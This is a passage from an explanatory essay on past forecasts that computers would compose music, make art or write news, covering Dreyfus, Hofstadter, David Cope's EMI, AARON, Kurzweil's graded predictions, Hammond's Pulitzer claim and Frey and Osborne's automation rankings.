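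That claim turned out to be wrong, since the machines that now translate and write songs are digital computers. Someone defending Dreyfus could argue, with some justification, that he was really attacking programs made of explicit rules, which trained models are not. He quoted two researchers who complained in the early 1960s that no program could come up with its own features for recognising a pattern, a limit that training later removed. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a trained model. But Dreyfus said outright that such machines could not be digital computers. He was right that writing more rules would not produce them, but he mistook a limit of that method for a limit of the hardware.

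Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in 1968 in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which is available on The Daily Papert. He complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might do a task as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. The complaint applies to nearly every claim that machines will never make art. It does not support Simon's dates, though, because an algorithm that could exist will not necessarily be found within ten years.

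Dreyfus expanded his argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), after Simon's deadline had passed. He now attacked the assumptions behind the optimism, including the ideas that a person's skills must rest on rules and that the world divides into separate facts a programmer could list. He also put more weight on the body, arguing that people know what matters in a situation because they have needs and a body that moves about among things. This version applies more to the arts than the 1965 paper did, since it suggests that a machine would need something like a human life before it could do what people do.

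### After 1973, fewer dates

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years. He guessed, without confidence, that he would have found it persuasive at the time. By his reading, excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and afterwards few experts talked of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that human-level machines would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the forecast could hardly be wrong.

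Just before this retreat, four researchers in California polled AI specialists about the products their field might lead to (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The method is meant to let a group share information without its most senior member setting the answer. One of the hypothetical products was for creative work. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetics*, a paper that took the poll as its starting point, gives its name as "creation and valuation systems".

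The poll asked for two dates for each product, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version. In this respect it was better designed than most forecasts of the time and many later ones. A commercial version has to find buyers, so it is closer to deployment than a prototype, which is a demonstration. An expert could predict that a composing machine would work long before anyone would pay for it, which a single-date forecast like Simon's did not allow.

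Another poll from the same period is easy to confuse with this one, because Firschein and colleagues printed its results too. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes how the British researcher Donald Michie reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. They predicted when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human, not when they would produce creative work. As Muehlhauser gives the figures, 27% expected such machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group was wrong by 1992. Most people would say the second group was wrong too, since its time ran out in 2022, just as chatbots were starting to reach the public. The least hopeful answer, which was also the most popular, has therefore held up best. Simon's 1957 dates may never have represented the field, and by 1972 they did not.

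### Hofstadter's "not soon"

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, an American computer scientist and keen pianist, published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about how minds might arise from simple parts. It won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many readers into AI research. Near the end, in a list of questions about the future of AI, he asked whether a program would ever write beautiful music and answered, "Yes, but not soon."

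Hofstadter's reason was that music is a language of emotions, so a program would need emotions as complex as ours before it could write anything beautiful. He scorned the idea that people might soon buy a cheap desktop music box that would turn out pieces Bach or Chopin could have written. To compose like them, he said, a program would have to make its own way through the world and know loneliness, longing and grief. Jefferson had similarly demanded a sonnet written from felt emotion, but Hofstadter was making a forecast. He expected that programs without feeling would not produce good music at all, which listeners could test.

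As an exception, he allowed that programs might soon produce what he called forgeries, shallow imitations of the grammar of earlier music. He was sure this grammar captured only a small part of what makes a piece expressive.

### How David Cope's program worked

Two years later David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work on such an imitator. Cope (1999), in *Facing the Music*, recalls that he first wanted a program that composed in his own style, but found he was too close to his music to define it, so he turned to composers he had studied since his youth. By 1991 the program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (usually called EMI or Emmy), had produced pieces in the manner of Bach, Mozart, Chopin, Stravinsky and others.

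Hiller and Isaacson had started with rules from textbooks, but Cope gave his program a set of scores by one composer, which it cut into small pieces and recombined.

The method is easiest to follow in Bach's chorales, which are hymn settings for four voices. The program cuts each chorale into fragments about a beat long. It stores each fragment with the notes its four voices start on and the notes they move to on the next beat. Suppose one fragment starts on a C major chord and its voices then move to F, A, F and C, from the bass upward. In the original chorale, the next fragment starts on those four notes. The program finds every other fragment that also starts on them, perhaps from three different chorales, and picks one at random. That fragment leads to another set of notes, and the program searches again.

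Every join is therefore one that Bach could have made, because each voice moves to the same note as in his original. The programmer doesn't have to write the rules of harmony into the program because the fragments already follow them. The method is similar to the Markov chain in the last movement of the *Illiac Suite*, but it takes its probabilities from real music and uses whole chords instead of single notes.

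Joining beats this way produces music that is correct from moment to moment but wanders. To address this, Cope borrowed techniques from programs that analyse sentences, so that his program could label fragments by their role in a phrase, such as building or resolving tension, and use them where that role was needed. He also had it look for what he called signatures, short patterns that recur in several works by one composer and help a listener to recognise him, and reuse them whole. Cope wrote that he and others had previously dismissed many of the patterns it found as clichés, if they had noticed them at all.

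In later terms, the program falls between hand-written rules and training. Its style came from examples, but Cope hand-wrote the procedure for analysing them, in some 20,000 lines of code. It could only imitate music that somebody had chosen and fed into it. By 1999 it had produced more than 6,000 works.

Cope selected and worked on the program's pieces before releasing them. Discussing an opera in the style of Mahler, he says he usually rejects output that stays too close to an original. The program could not set words to music, so he made several English translations of the German text and used whichever fitted the tune best. The music that made his program famous was therefore not an unselected sample, as the *Illiac Suite*'s composers had insisted theirs was. It is better evidence of what a computer and a musician could do together than of what the program usually produced.

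### The concert in Oregon

The best-known test took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. A pianist played three pieces in the style of Bach to an audience, without saying who had written which. One was by Bach, one by the program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience voted that the program's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's.

People have retold the story ever since as proof that a machine could pass for Bach. It is good evidence that the imitation was close, because the audience included people who knew the style, and they picked the program's piece as the Bach even though the real one was also played. But it is a weak measurement. Three pieces can be matched to three authors in only six ways, and two of those get every piece wrong. An audience guessing at random would pick the program's piece as the Bach one time in three.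 A lopsided vote would be much stronger evidence than a narrow one, but the usual accounts give only the winners.

The test also used only one piece from each author, so a dull piece by Larson or an untypical one by Bach could have settled the result. Short two-part keyboard pieces are among Bach's more regular works, and a program that works beat by beat has fewer chances to become incoherent in a short piece. Cope admitted a similar problem with a test in his 1999 article, which printed three sentences by Shakespeare and seven from a program that imitated him. He said that taking the sentences out of context made them harder to tell apart.

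Most importantly, Larson's colleagues and students had to say which piece was Bach's, but not whether any of the pieces was worth hearing again. Noll's Bell Labs viewers had similarly tried to spot the computer's Mondrian, but Noll had also asked them which picture they preferred.

Hofstadter tried something similar with a more expert audience. At lectures he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by the program. At the Eastman School of Music in New York State, many of the music theorists and composers present thought the program's mazurka was the one by Chopin. They heard the music only once and had no score to study, but they almost certainly knew a lot about Chopin.

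### Listeners who knew the source

Most people who heard the program's music knew that a program had composed it. Cope's article is mostly a list of the ways he thought this knowledge stopped them from listening.

One record company told David Cope that his program's music was not contemporary because it sounded classical, and classical companies told him it was not classical because it was new. A cooperative of computer-music composers decided it was not computer music because it did not sound like computer music. Centaur Records eventually released two discs, in 1994 and 1997. In 1989 a local reviewer wrote about a concert two weeks before it took place, admitting that he had heard none of the program's music and did not want to.

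Cope also complained that the program could not satisfy critics, whether or not people performed its music. When people played the music well at a festival in 1989, the critic Stephen Smoliar credited the players. Cope then recorded a disc on a computer-controlled piano, without a performer's interpretation, and the reviewer Jason Vantomme found it hard to judge because it lacked human expression.

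Cope's complaint is less convincing than it looks, because it treats two people as one critic who switched between views to suit the result. Smoliar and Vantomme each held a sensible view. Performance contributes a great deal to how good a piece sounds, and a mechanical performance makes a piece hard to assess. BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts* notes that until quite recently researchers put most of their effort into programs that composed or improvised and little into expressive performance, so the whole field faced this difficulty.

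Cope has a stronger case against listeners who judged the music only by how closely it matched the composer it imitated. They would dismiss a piece as pastiche if the match was close and as a failure if it wasn't, though composers have always quoted themselves and each other. But the program was built to imitate, so listeners told that a piece was in the style of Mozart would naturally compare it with Mozart.

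Some critics listened and still thought little of the music. Jim Aikin, who wrote for *Keyboard* magazine, started out enthusiastic about a tape of the program's Mozart. The phrases, bass lines and endings were all in the right places. "The trouble is, it was bad Mozart," he wrote in 1993. His judgment would have been the same if a student had written it. Aikin also claimed that no program could produce good Mozart, even in theory. Cope replied that Aikin had judged future output before hearing it. That is a fair response to the claim about what programs could do, but it doesn't address Aikin's criticism of the music on the tape.

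Other reviewers treated the program as a tool for research. One thought that it clearly succeeded in recreating historical styles and asked what that signified. Another wrote that people could already do the job much better, and that the program's value lay in learning how music works. A 1997 *New Scientist* article said that the program sometimes produced music "as sublime as Mozart's" but could not tell a work of genius from lift music. Cope thought that this distinction was too subjective for the failure to count against a machine, but he made it himself so that only the good pieces would reach a concert.

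None of the critics he quotes says the music has considerable aesthetic value, which is what Simon and Newell had predicted critics would say by 1967. If the Oregon vote counted as acceptance, the prediction would have taken 40 years to come true instead of ten. But the prediction was about critics judging the music's value, and the Oregon vote was a guessing game for concertgoers.

Cope made a forecast of his own in the same article. He had written a second program, CUE, which worked alongside a composer and could supply the next note, phrase or movement in that composer's style. He believed that during the next millennium composers would actively use such programs and that they would become commonplace. The thousand-year horizon made this a low-risk prediction, but Cope correctly foresaw that people would use machines to continue work they had begun, and this took only about a quarter of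 a century.

Cope said he was the composer, since Bach and Mahler had not written these pieces and the program did nothing without him. In the early 2000s he destroyed the program's databases of scores, partly because listeners seemed unable to value any one piece when he could always make another.

### AARON

Harold Cohen's pictures raised the same question about authorship. He was an established British painter who had represented his country at the Venice Biennale before he learned to program in California in the late 1960s. From the early 1970s until his death in 2016 he developed AARON, a program that drew and later coloured its own compositions. Cohen wrote rules into AARON, such as how plants branch and how the parts of a body join, instead of giving it pictures to imitate. Each run produced a new drawing within those rules. For years he coloured the drawings himself, until he had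 worked out rules for colour as well. The San Francisco Museum of Modern Art and the Tate Gallery in London had both shown the work by 1983, so a program had gained a kind of acceptance earlier than the sceptics would have expected. But visitors were looking at a known painter's project, and Cohen himself was reluctant to call AARON creative because it could not revise its own rules. As with Xenakis's computer-calculated music, critics admired the artist who used the machine.

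### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter came across Cope's program in the mid-1990s, and it upset him. He could have used his exception for forgeries to argue that the program imitated grammar, as he had predicted in 1979, and that beautiful music still required a life. He did insist on the facts behind that defence. Cope quotes him from 1997 as saying that the program had no model of life experience, had no sense of itself and had "never heard a note of music". But he also admitted that he had played its imitation of Chopin on his own piano and been moved by it.

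He saw three possible explanations, and all of them discouraged him. Music might be shallower than he had thought, or people might be, or computer programs might be much deeper than anyone imagined. He did not conclude that a composer's soul was irrelevant to the music, but he said that if it was, he had "been fooled by music" all his life.

Hofstadter also considered a less gloomy explanation, that the feeling came from Chopin. Chopin had written the fragments and made each join between them, and the program had no style until someone gave it one. This comforted Hofstadter only a little, because if small pieces of a composer's music keep their power when a program shuffles them, then more of the effect lies in the pieces, and less in the whole, than he had believed. Cope did not share this worry, and wrote that when he heard soul in the music, it was his own.

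Another of Hofstadter's 1979 forecasts failed at about the same time. He had expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes be bored with chess. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, could only play chess. In both cases Hofstadter had assumed that a program with narrow abilities could not do a task that draws on a person's whole mind.

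Cope's program stayed on Hofstadter's mind for years. Speaking to engineers at Google in 2014, he said he was terrified that creativity and feeling would turn out to be easy to mechanise, and gave the program's imitation of Chopin as a reason. In interviews in the summer of 2023, after the arrival of chatbots such as ChatGPT, he said he had long thought machines of human ability were very far off, perhaps hundreds of years away. Losing this belief had been traumatic, he said, and he now expected computers to overtake people before long. He was speaking of intelligence in general, not only music. That July he also wrote in *The Atlantic* about an essay that GPT-4 had produced in his voice, explaining why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought it sounded nothing like him.

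## Dated predictions by technologists, 1990 to 2019

While Hofstadter worried about Cope's program, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to machines that could do much more. In 1965, as a teenager, he had played a piano piece on the television show *I've Got a Secret*. The actor Henry Morgan, one of the panelists, guessed his secret, which was that a computer he had built and programmed had composed the piece. Kurzweil later founded companies that sold text scanners, speech recognition software and musical instruments. He also wrote books full of predictions, many of them with dates.

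### How Kurzweil got his dates

Around 1980 Kurzweil began collecting figures on technological progress, because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. He found that the amount of computing a dollar could buy had grown at a fairly steady rate through wars and recessions. If that amount doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns, and used it to estimate what computers could do by a given year.

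Kurzweil could use the trend to predict when a fast computer would be cheap, but he had to make his own assumptions about when somebody would write a program that used the speed to compose music and whether anyone would want to hear the result.

In his first book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that people would create the vast majority of commercial music on computer-based synthesizers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he reported that most of the musical sounds in films, television and recordings now came from digital synthesizers. That was a fair claim of success, and it was a prediction of deployment, which few forecasters get right. But it concerned instruments, and people were still writing the music. Kurzweil also knew the business from the inside, having founded a company after a 1982 conversation with Stevie Wonder. It made a keyboard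 that imitated a grand piano, and he sold the company to a Korean piano maker in 1990.

### What he predicted for 2009

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided his account of 2009 into 147 predictions and graded them himself. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Of the 20 under the arts heading, he called 18 correct and 2 partially correct.

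Three of the 20 are about games and virtual worlds. The table gives the other 17, with related ones grouped together.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | By the end of 2009 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer screen is a medium of choice for visual art | Correct | Right: illustrators and film studios worked on screens as a matter of course | Still right |
| Most visual art is a collaboration between artists and "intelligent art software" | Correct | Wrong: artists used software, but its intelligence went into jobs like removing red eyes from photographs | Image generators have made such collaboration common, though plenty of artists do without it |
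| Wall displays that change pictures on a spoken command, or show art that software makes on the spot, are popular | Correct | Mostly wrong: people bought digital photo frames, but few took spoken commands or made their own art | Televisions that display art have become a normal product; live machine-made art on the wall is still unusual |
| Musicians routinely jam with "cybernetic musicians" | Correct | Half right: software could play along by following chords and set patterns | Trained models can improvise with a player, but this is far from routine |
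| People without musical training make music, with the help of composing software (two predictions) | Both correct | Half right: programs could turn typed chords into an arrangement, and phone apps made simple music | Right by about 2024, when apps such as Suno made whole songs from a sentence |
| Musicians use controllers that imitate acoustic instruments, that need no fine motor skill, or that are wholly new (three predictions) | All correct | Right | Still right |
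| There is a surge of interest in "air" controllers, which people play by moving their bodies | Correct | Wrong: the examples were mostly games and a phone app | Still a niche |
| Music made from the listener's own brainwaves is a popular genre | Partially correct | Wrong: the company working on it never sold it | Still wrong |
| Writers use voice-activated word processing | Correct | Half right: some did, but most typed | Dictation is much better, and most writers still type |
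| Grammar checkers are useful, and people widely use software to improve their style (two predictions) | Correct; partially correct | Half right: the best checker in one test repaired half of the commonest errors | Right: chatbots do both jobs |
| Most written documents reach readers without paper | Correct | Mostly right, though not for books | The same: print still outsells e-books |
| People widely use software to translate written works | Correct | Mostly right for web pages, though not for published books | Right for many more kinds of text |
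| Software affects writing less than art or music, though "cybernetic" authors are emerging | Correct | Right: the authors were a few crude programs | Language models ended the lag in the early 2020s |

By these verdicts, seven of the 17 predictions were right or mostly right by the deadline, six were half right and four were wrong or mostly wrong. The successes are nearly all about tools and distribution, such as screens, keyboards and paperless documents. Kurzweil's predictions that software would do some of the creative work were too early. He said ordinary people would be able to make songs with composing software by 2009. They now can, but it took about 25 years instead of ten, a ratio of 2.5.

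### Volunteers grade the same book

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was not satisfied with the online gradings he found of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He began by picking ten of the predictions at random and judging them himself (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). He thought five were true to some extent and four false to some extent, and he could not classify the last.

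Since one person's judgement is unreliable, he then recruited nine volunteers. Kurzweil's account of 2009 was divided into 172 predictions, which the volunteers marked on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for "cannot decide", 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. One of the nine, Olivia Schaefer, marked all 172. Another group graded the predictions separately through Youtopia, a website for volunteers.

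| Grader | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 172 predictions | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil's row leaves out the 12% of predictions that he called partially correct. The volunteers' percentages hardly changed when Armstrong gave each of the nine equal weight, so Schaefer's large share of the work did not distort them. The percentages cover every subject in the book, including warfare and medicine, and Armstrong did not report the arts separately.

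### Why the grades differ so much

Even if Armstrong's volunteers had marked every "cannot decide" as true, Kurzweil's score would have been only 54%, so undecidable predictions explain little of the gap. Most of it probably comes from how the graders read words like "are" and "popular".

Kurzweil tends to count a prediction as correct if the thing exists and some people use it. He had predicted displays that project images into the eye, and critics marked this false. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving?*, he replied that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. That is a fair defence of a sentence that says only "there will be", but it works badly for his prediction that "*most* visual art is the result of collaboration" with intelligent software. His evidence for that prediction was similar, a list of clever features in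 Photoshop and similar programs. A reader in 1999 would have taken it as a claim about how widely artists would use such software, but Kurzweil graded it more like a claim about what the software could do.

Kurzweil also interpreted his predictions loosely. He counted the game *Guitar Hero*, in which players press buttons on a plastic guitar in time to recorded songs, as evidence for four separate music predictions. His example of software that lets people without musical knowledge compose was Cope's program, although Cope was a professional composer. For five of the 20 arts predictions, he cited something in which he had a personal stake. These included the display in his own company's reception area, where Cohen's program AARON painted a new picture every two minutes, and his own poetry program, which he cited as the emerging "cybernetic" author.

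Kurzweil and the volunteers also differed in how they treated late predictions. Kurzweil graded some predictions "essentially correct" when they were still a few years away, reasoning that he had been forecasting decades, not years. A volunteer judging the world of 2009 had no reason to make that allowance.

The success rate also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same material and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%. The rate fell to 86% when he split the text into 147 predictions. Splitting can lower a forecaster's score when several statements depend on one false assumption, because a single mistake then counts several times. It can also raise the score by counting an easy remark separately. For example, one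 of the volunteers graded the forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel as false, then graded the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional as true.

The volunteers may have been too harsh. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that they didn't know about the newest products, and that readers of a rationalist web forum would naturally be less charitable to Kurzweil than he was to himself. But neither group had a reputation to defend, and the two groups' results are much closer to each other than to Kurzweil's. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% was well above chance, but admitted when pressed that there was no decent way to estimate chance for such varied predictions.

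### What he predicted for 2019

Kurzweil made fewer predictions about the arts for 2019, and they were bolder.

| Prediction for 2019 | By the end of 2019 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual artists, musicians and authors are emerging, and people take them seriously | Half right: they existed, but few critics took them seriously | Right for music, less clearly for the other arts |
| These artists usually have ties to people or organisations that gave them knowledge and technique | Right | Still right |
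| Interest in their work has gone beyond the novelty of a creative machine | Mostly wrong: when Christie's sold a machine-made portrait for $432,500 in 2018, the novelty was the attraction | Right for the listeners who put AI songs in the charts |
| Human artists typically collaborate with machine intelligence | Wrong, unless any editing software counts | Common, but not clearly typical |
| Virtual-experience software earns more than any other kind of art or entertainment | Right if video games count, wrong if he meant virtual reality | The same |

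The prediction that people would take machine artists seriously, which concerns acceptance, was not far off. If the charting songs of 2026 fulfil it, it took 27 years instead of the predicted 20, or about 1.4 times as long. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a similar prediction, which took several times that long to come true.

Armstrong ran a second grading in the spring of 2020, this time with 105 statements about 2019. He gave volunteers the same scale, which is set out in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, and asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019. The instruction mattered because the pandemic had just moved most lessons and meetings online, which Kurzweil had predicted for other reasons. Thirty-four people responded, and most graded all 105 statements.

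Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were much less accurate than his predictions for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12% as true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Predictions about virtual reality hurt his score the most. He had expected phone calls in which the other person seemed to be in the room, and artificial touch as convincing as real touch. The software engineer Dan Luu separately graded several well-known futurists and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

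These scores probably make Kurzweil's record on the arts look worse than it is. A commenter on Armstrong's first exercise thought that Kurzweil's errors were mostly about hardware and biology, and that his software forecasts were generally much better. Machine-made songs and pictures are products of software, and cheap computing did turn out to matter for making them, because training a model on millions of recordings takes an enormous amount of computation. Kurzweil was right to expect more from cheap computing than people who judged the future by hand-written rules did.

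He also predicted that in 2029 many of the leading artists would be machines, and that these machines would no longer need ties to any human organisation. Neither prediction is close to true at the end of 2026, and even the Korean number one had two human producers.

### British Telecom's synthetic celebrities

In the early 2000s, British Telecom published technology timelines compiled by its futurologists Ian Pearson and Ian Neild. The timelines included a prediction that synthetic characters would make up a quarter of television celebrities by about 2010.

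This numerical forecast of deployment was wrong by a wide margin. The best-known synthetic performer of the time was Hatsune Miku, an animated Japanese singer whose voice came from a program that went on sale in 2007. She filled concert halls, but people wrote her songs and animated her movements. A performer like her would have satisfied the entry, since a "synthetic" celebrity need not be intelligent. BT had no obvious product that depended on the forecast, but its timelines brought the company publicity, which short, startling entries tend to attract.

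### Hammond's Pulitzer Prize

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had a more direct interest because he was a founder of Narrative Science, a Chicago company whose software turned data into prose. Given the box score of a baseball game, the program picked out the important events, chose an angle and wrote a short report with a headline. Journalists at the company supplied the templates, so the software relied on hand-written rules.

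In September 2011 a *New York Times* reporter talked to Hammond about someone else's forecast that a program might win a Pulitzer Prize within 20 years. Hammond expected it sooner, and Narrative Science (2011) recorded his reply on its blog. "In five years," he said, "a computer program will win a Pulitzer Prize", and he would be damned if it wasn't his company's technology.

This forecast of acceptance is unusually easy to check, because a jury of journalists announces the winners every year, and it failed. In February 2016, before the deadline, Hammond told the *Times* that the prize was still a worthy goal but a more distant one, according to Northwestern University's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science* (2016). Two months later he said only that a machine would win "one day", in an article that The Baron's *AI is already making inroads into journalism* reproduces.

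By then Hammond's company had 80 employees and 70 customers, most of them in fields such as finance and consulting, who used the software to explain investment portfolios and trading records. The company did well with routine prose, but Hammond had predicted that software would win a Pulitzer. Investigative reporters win Pulitzers by finding out things that nobody has put into a database. Two winning entries in 2024 relied on machine learning, to search police files in one case and satellite images in the other, but people reported and wrote both. The 20-year forecast that Hammond rejected runs until 2031.

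### Nine stories in ten

Hammond's other forecast is harder to score. In December 2011 he argued in a blog post that computers would generate 90% of news within 15 years. Common Sense Journalism's *News generated by computers* (2011) summarises his reasons: businesses, governments and sports bodies were producing more and more data, and computers were learning to handle text that once needed a person to interpret it. Northwestern University's *Wired Magazine Features Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science* (2012) notes that he repeated the estimate to *Wired* in the spring of 2012, this time as more than 90%. The 15-year period in the blog post ends this month, and the one he gave *Wired* ends in the spring of 2027.

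*What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?* (Blackman, 2012) quotes the *Wired* passage in which Hammond expects the total amount of news to grow enormously, because software could cover events that no journalist covers. Boing Boing (2013) gives his favourite kind of example, a lively account of every Little League baseball game in the country. If human reporters keep writing 1,000 stories a week, machines reach 90% of the total by writing 9,000 more, so he was not predicting that nine in ten reporters would lose their jobs.

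Part of this happened quickly. In 2014 the Associated Press, the largest American news agency, began using software from Automated Insights to write up companies' quarterly results. Its output rose from about 300 such reports a quarter to more than 3,000. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* reprints one about Apple and calls it a little technical and boring, but says it has all the facts a journalist would be likely to include.

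Jenna Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran detection software on about 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and it classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share may well have grown since, but it would have had to grow tenfold in little over a year to fulfil Hammond's prediction of 90%. Hammond could answer that his millions of tiny reports would appear outside newspapers. Nobody publishes a count of all news, but if every automatic summary of a football match or a share price counts, 90% may be within reach while most of what people read still comes from reporters. On the ordinary meaning of "news", the forecast has failed, though by less than his Pulitzer prediction.

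Hammond was right that machines would mostly add writing rather than replace it, at least at first. But he expected them to use templates, which need tidy data, and most automatic text now comes from language models, which do not. Tableau, a data-analysis company owned by Salesforce, bought Narrative Science in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

### Khosla on the end of music

In June 2019 the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told a conference in Toronto that in ten years "you won't be listening to music". He said people would instead listen to custom equivalents of songs that software designed automatically for each person's brain, tastes and needs.

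For Khosla's claim to come true, machines must make the music people hear and make it for each listener individually. The claim covers nearly everybody, so it goes well beyond acceptance and even deployment. His firm, Khosla Ventures, had a financial interest in AI succeeding. It invested in OpenAI in 2019, a year before OpenAI released Jukebox, a model that generated songs with singing. In 2021 it backed Splash, a start-up with music-making software.

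Khosla's prediction falls due in June 2029. With three-quarters of the time gone, fully AI-generated tracks still draw no more than 3% of Deezer's streams. The technical part has proved more accurate, since anyone can now ask an app for a song about their bad week and have it within minutes, which was not possible when he spoke. But the hits of 2026 spread because large numbers of people heard the same recording, and a song that software makes for one listener cannot spread that way.

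## The forecast that creative jobs would be automated last, 2013 to 2026

Khosla was unusual in expecting software to take over an art early. Most forecasts of automation in the 2010s put writers, artists and designers among the last people whose jobs would be automated. The best-known source for this ranking is *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. Newspapers mostly quoted its estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne based that figure on the probability of computerisation they estimated for each of 702 occupations, and composers, authors and designers had some of the lowest.

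### How Frey and Osborne ranked 702 jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne began by judging 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's description in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what jobs involve, and marked it 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt confident about.

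Next they described each occupation with nine O*NET ratings, which represented three barriers to automation. For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves working in cramped spaces. For creative intelligence, they used originality, which O*NET defines as coming up with unusual or clever ideas, and knowledge of the fine arts. For social intelligence, they used perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

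They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It gave every occupation a hidden score, f, based on the nine ratings, and turned the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives about 95%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. The classifier learned its scores from the 70 labels, on the assumption that jobs with similar ratings have similar scores. For a job unlike any of the 70, the probability moves closer to 50%.

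Finally they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Label given by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 1.5% | None |
| Fashion designers | 2.1% | Not automatable |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | None |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% | None |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | None |
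| Interpreters and translators | 38% | None |
| Dishwashers | 77% | Automatable |
| Drivers of heavy lorries | 79% | None |
| Technical writers | 89% | Automatable |
| Cashiers | 97% | Automatable |
| Data entry keyers | 99% | Automatable |

Of the five artistic occupations at the top, the group had considered only fashion design directly. The other four figures come from the classifier, which scored composers and illustrators as low-risk because their ratings resembled those of jobs the group had called safe. The classifier's results could also differ from the group's own labels. It gave waiters a 94% chance of automation, although the group had marked them as not automatable.

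To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and tested it on the other half, a hundred times with different halves. Given a random pair of jobs, one labelled automatable and one not, the classifier ranked them as the group did about 89% of the time. This shows that the group labelled jobs consistently, but not that the labels were right, because the test only compared the group's opinions with each other.

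### Why creative work looked safe

Frey and Osborne took their definition of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who held that a creative idea must be both new and valuable. They thought computers could easily produce novelty, and cited Harold Cohen's AARON and David Cope's composing program as evidence. They considered value harder, because someone would have to state what makes a picture or a joke good clearly enough to put it in a program, and people disagree about that and change their minds. Unless this problem was solved, they thought, computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades".

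The rest of Frey and Osborne's argument suggests that creative work could be automated too. They wrote that, outside the three barriers, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, given enough data for a computer to find the patterns. They knew that computers could learn without written rules, and they expected this to overturn the old assumption that only routine work was at risk. For the arts, however, they returned to Burck's 1964 assumption that a person must write the standard down. Novels, recordings and illustrations were among the largest collections of data anyone could gather, and they already reflected what people value, because people had chosen which of them to make and publish.

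Frey and Osborne suggested reading their probabilities of automation as a rough timeline. A first wave would replace most workers in transport, offices and factories. After a "technological plateau", a second wave would come only when engineers had worked out how to automate creative and social intelligence.

Others arrived at a similar order by different methods. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in *Where machines could replace humans* (2016) that existing technology could take over 78% of the time people spend on predictable physical work, but only 18% of the time they spend applying expertise to decisions, planning and creative tasks. The machine-learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year expected machines to drive lorries by 2027 and write bestsellers by 2049. That September, Frey and Osborne (2016) published their method and 702 estimates in an academic journal,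 in *The future of employment*.

### Exposure to language models

In 2023 a new set of estimates nearly reversed the order. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated which jobs could be affected by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team used the same government database as Frey and Osborne, but judged more than 19,000 separate tasks instead of whole jobs.

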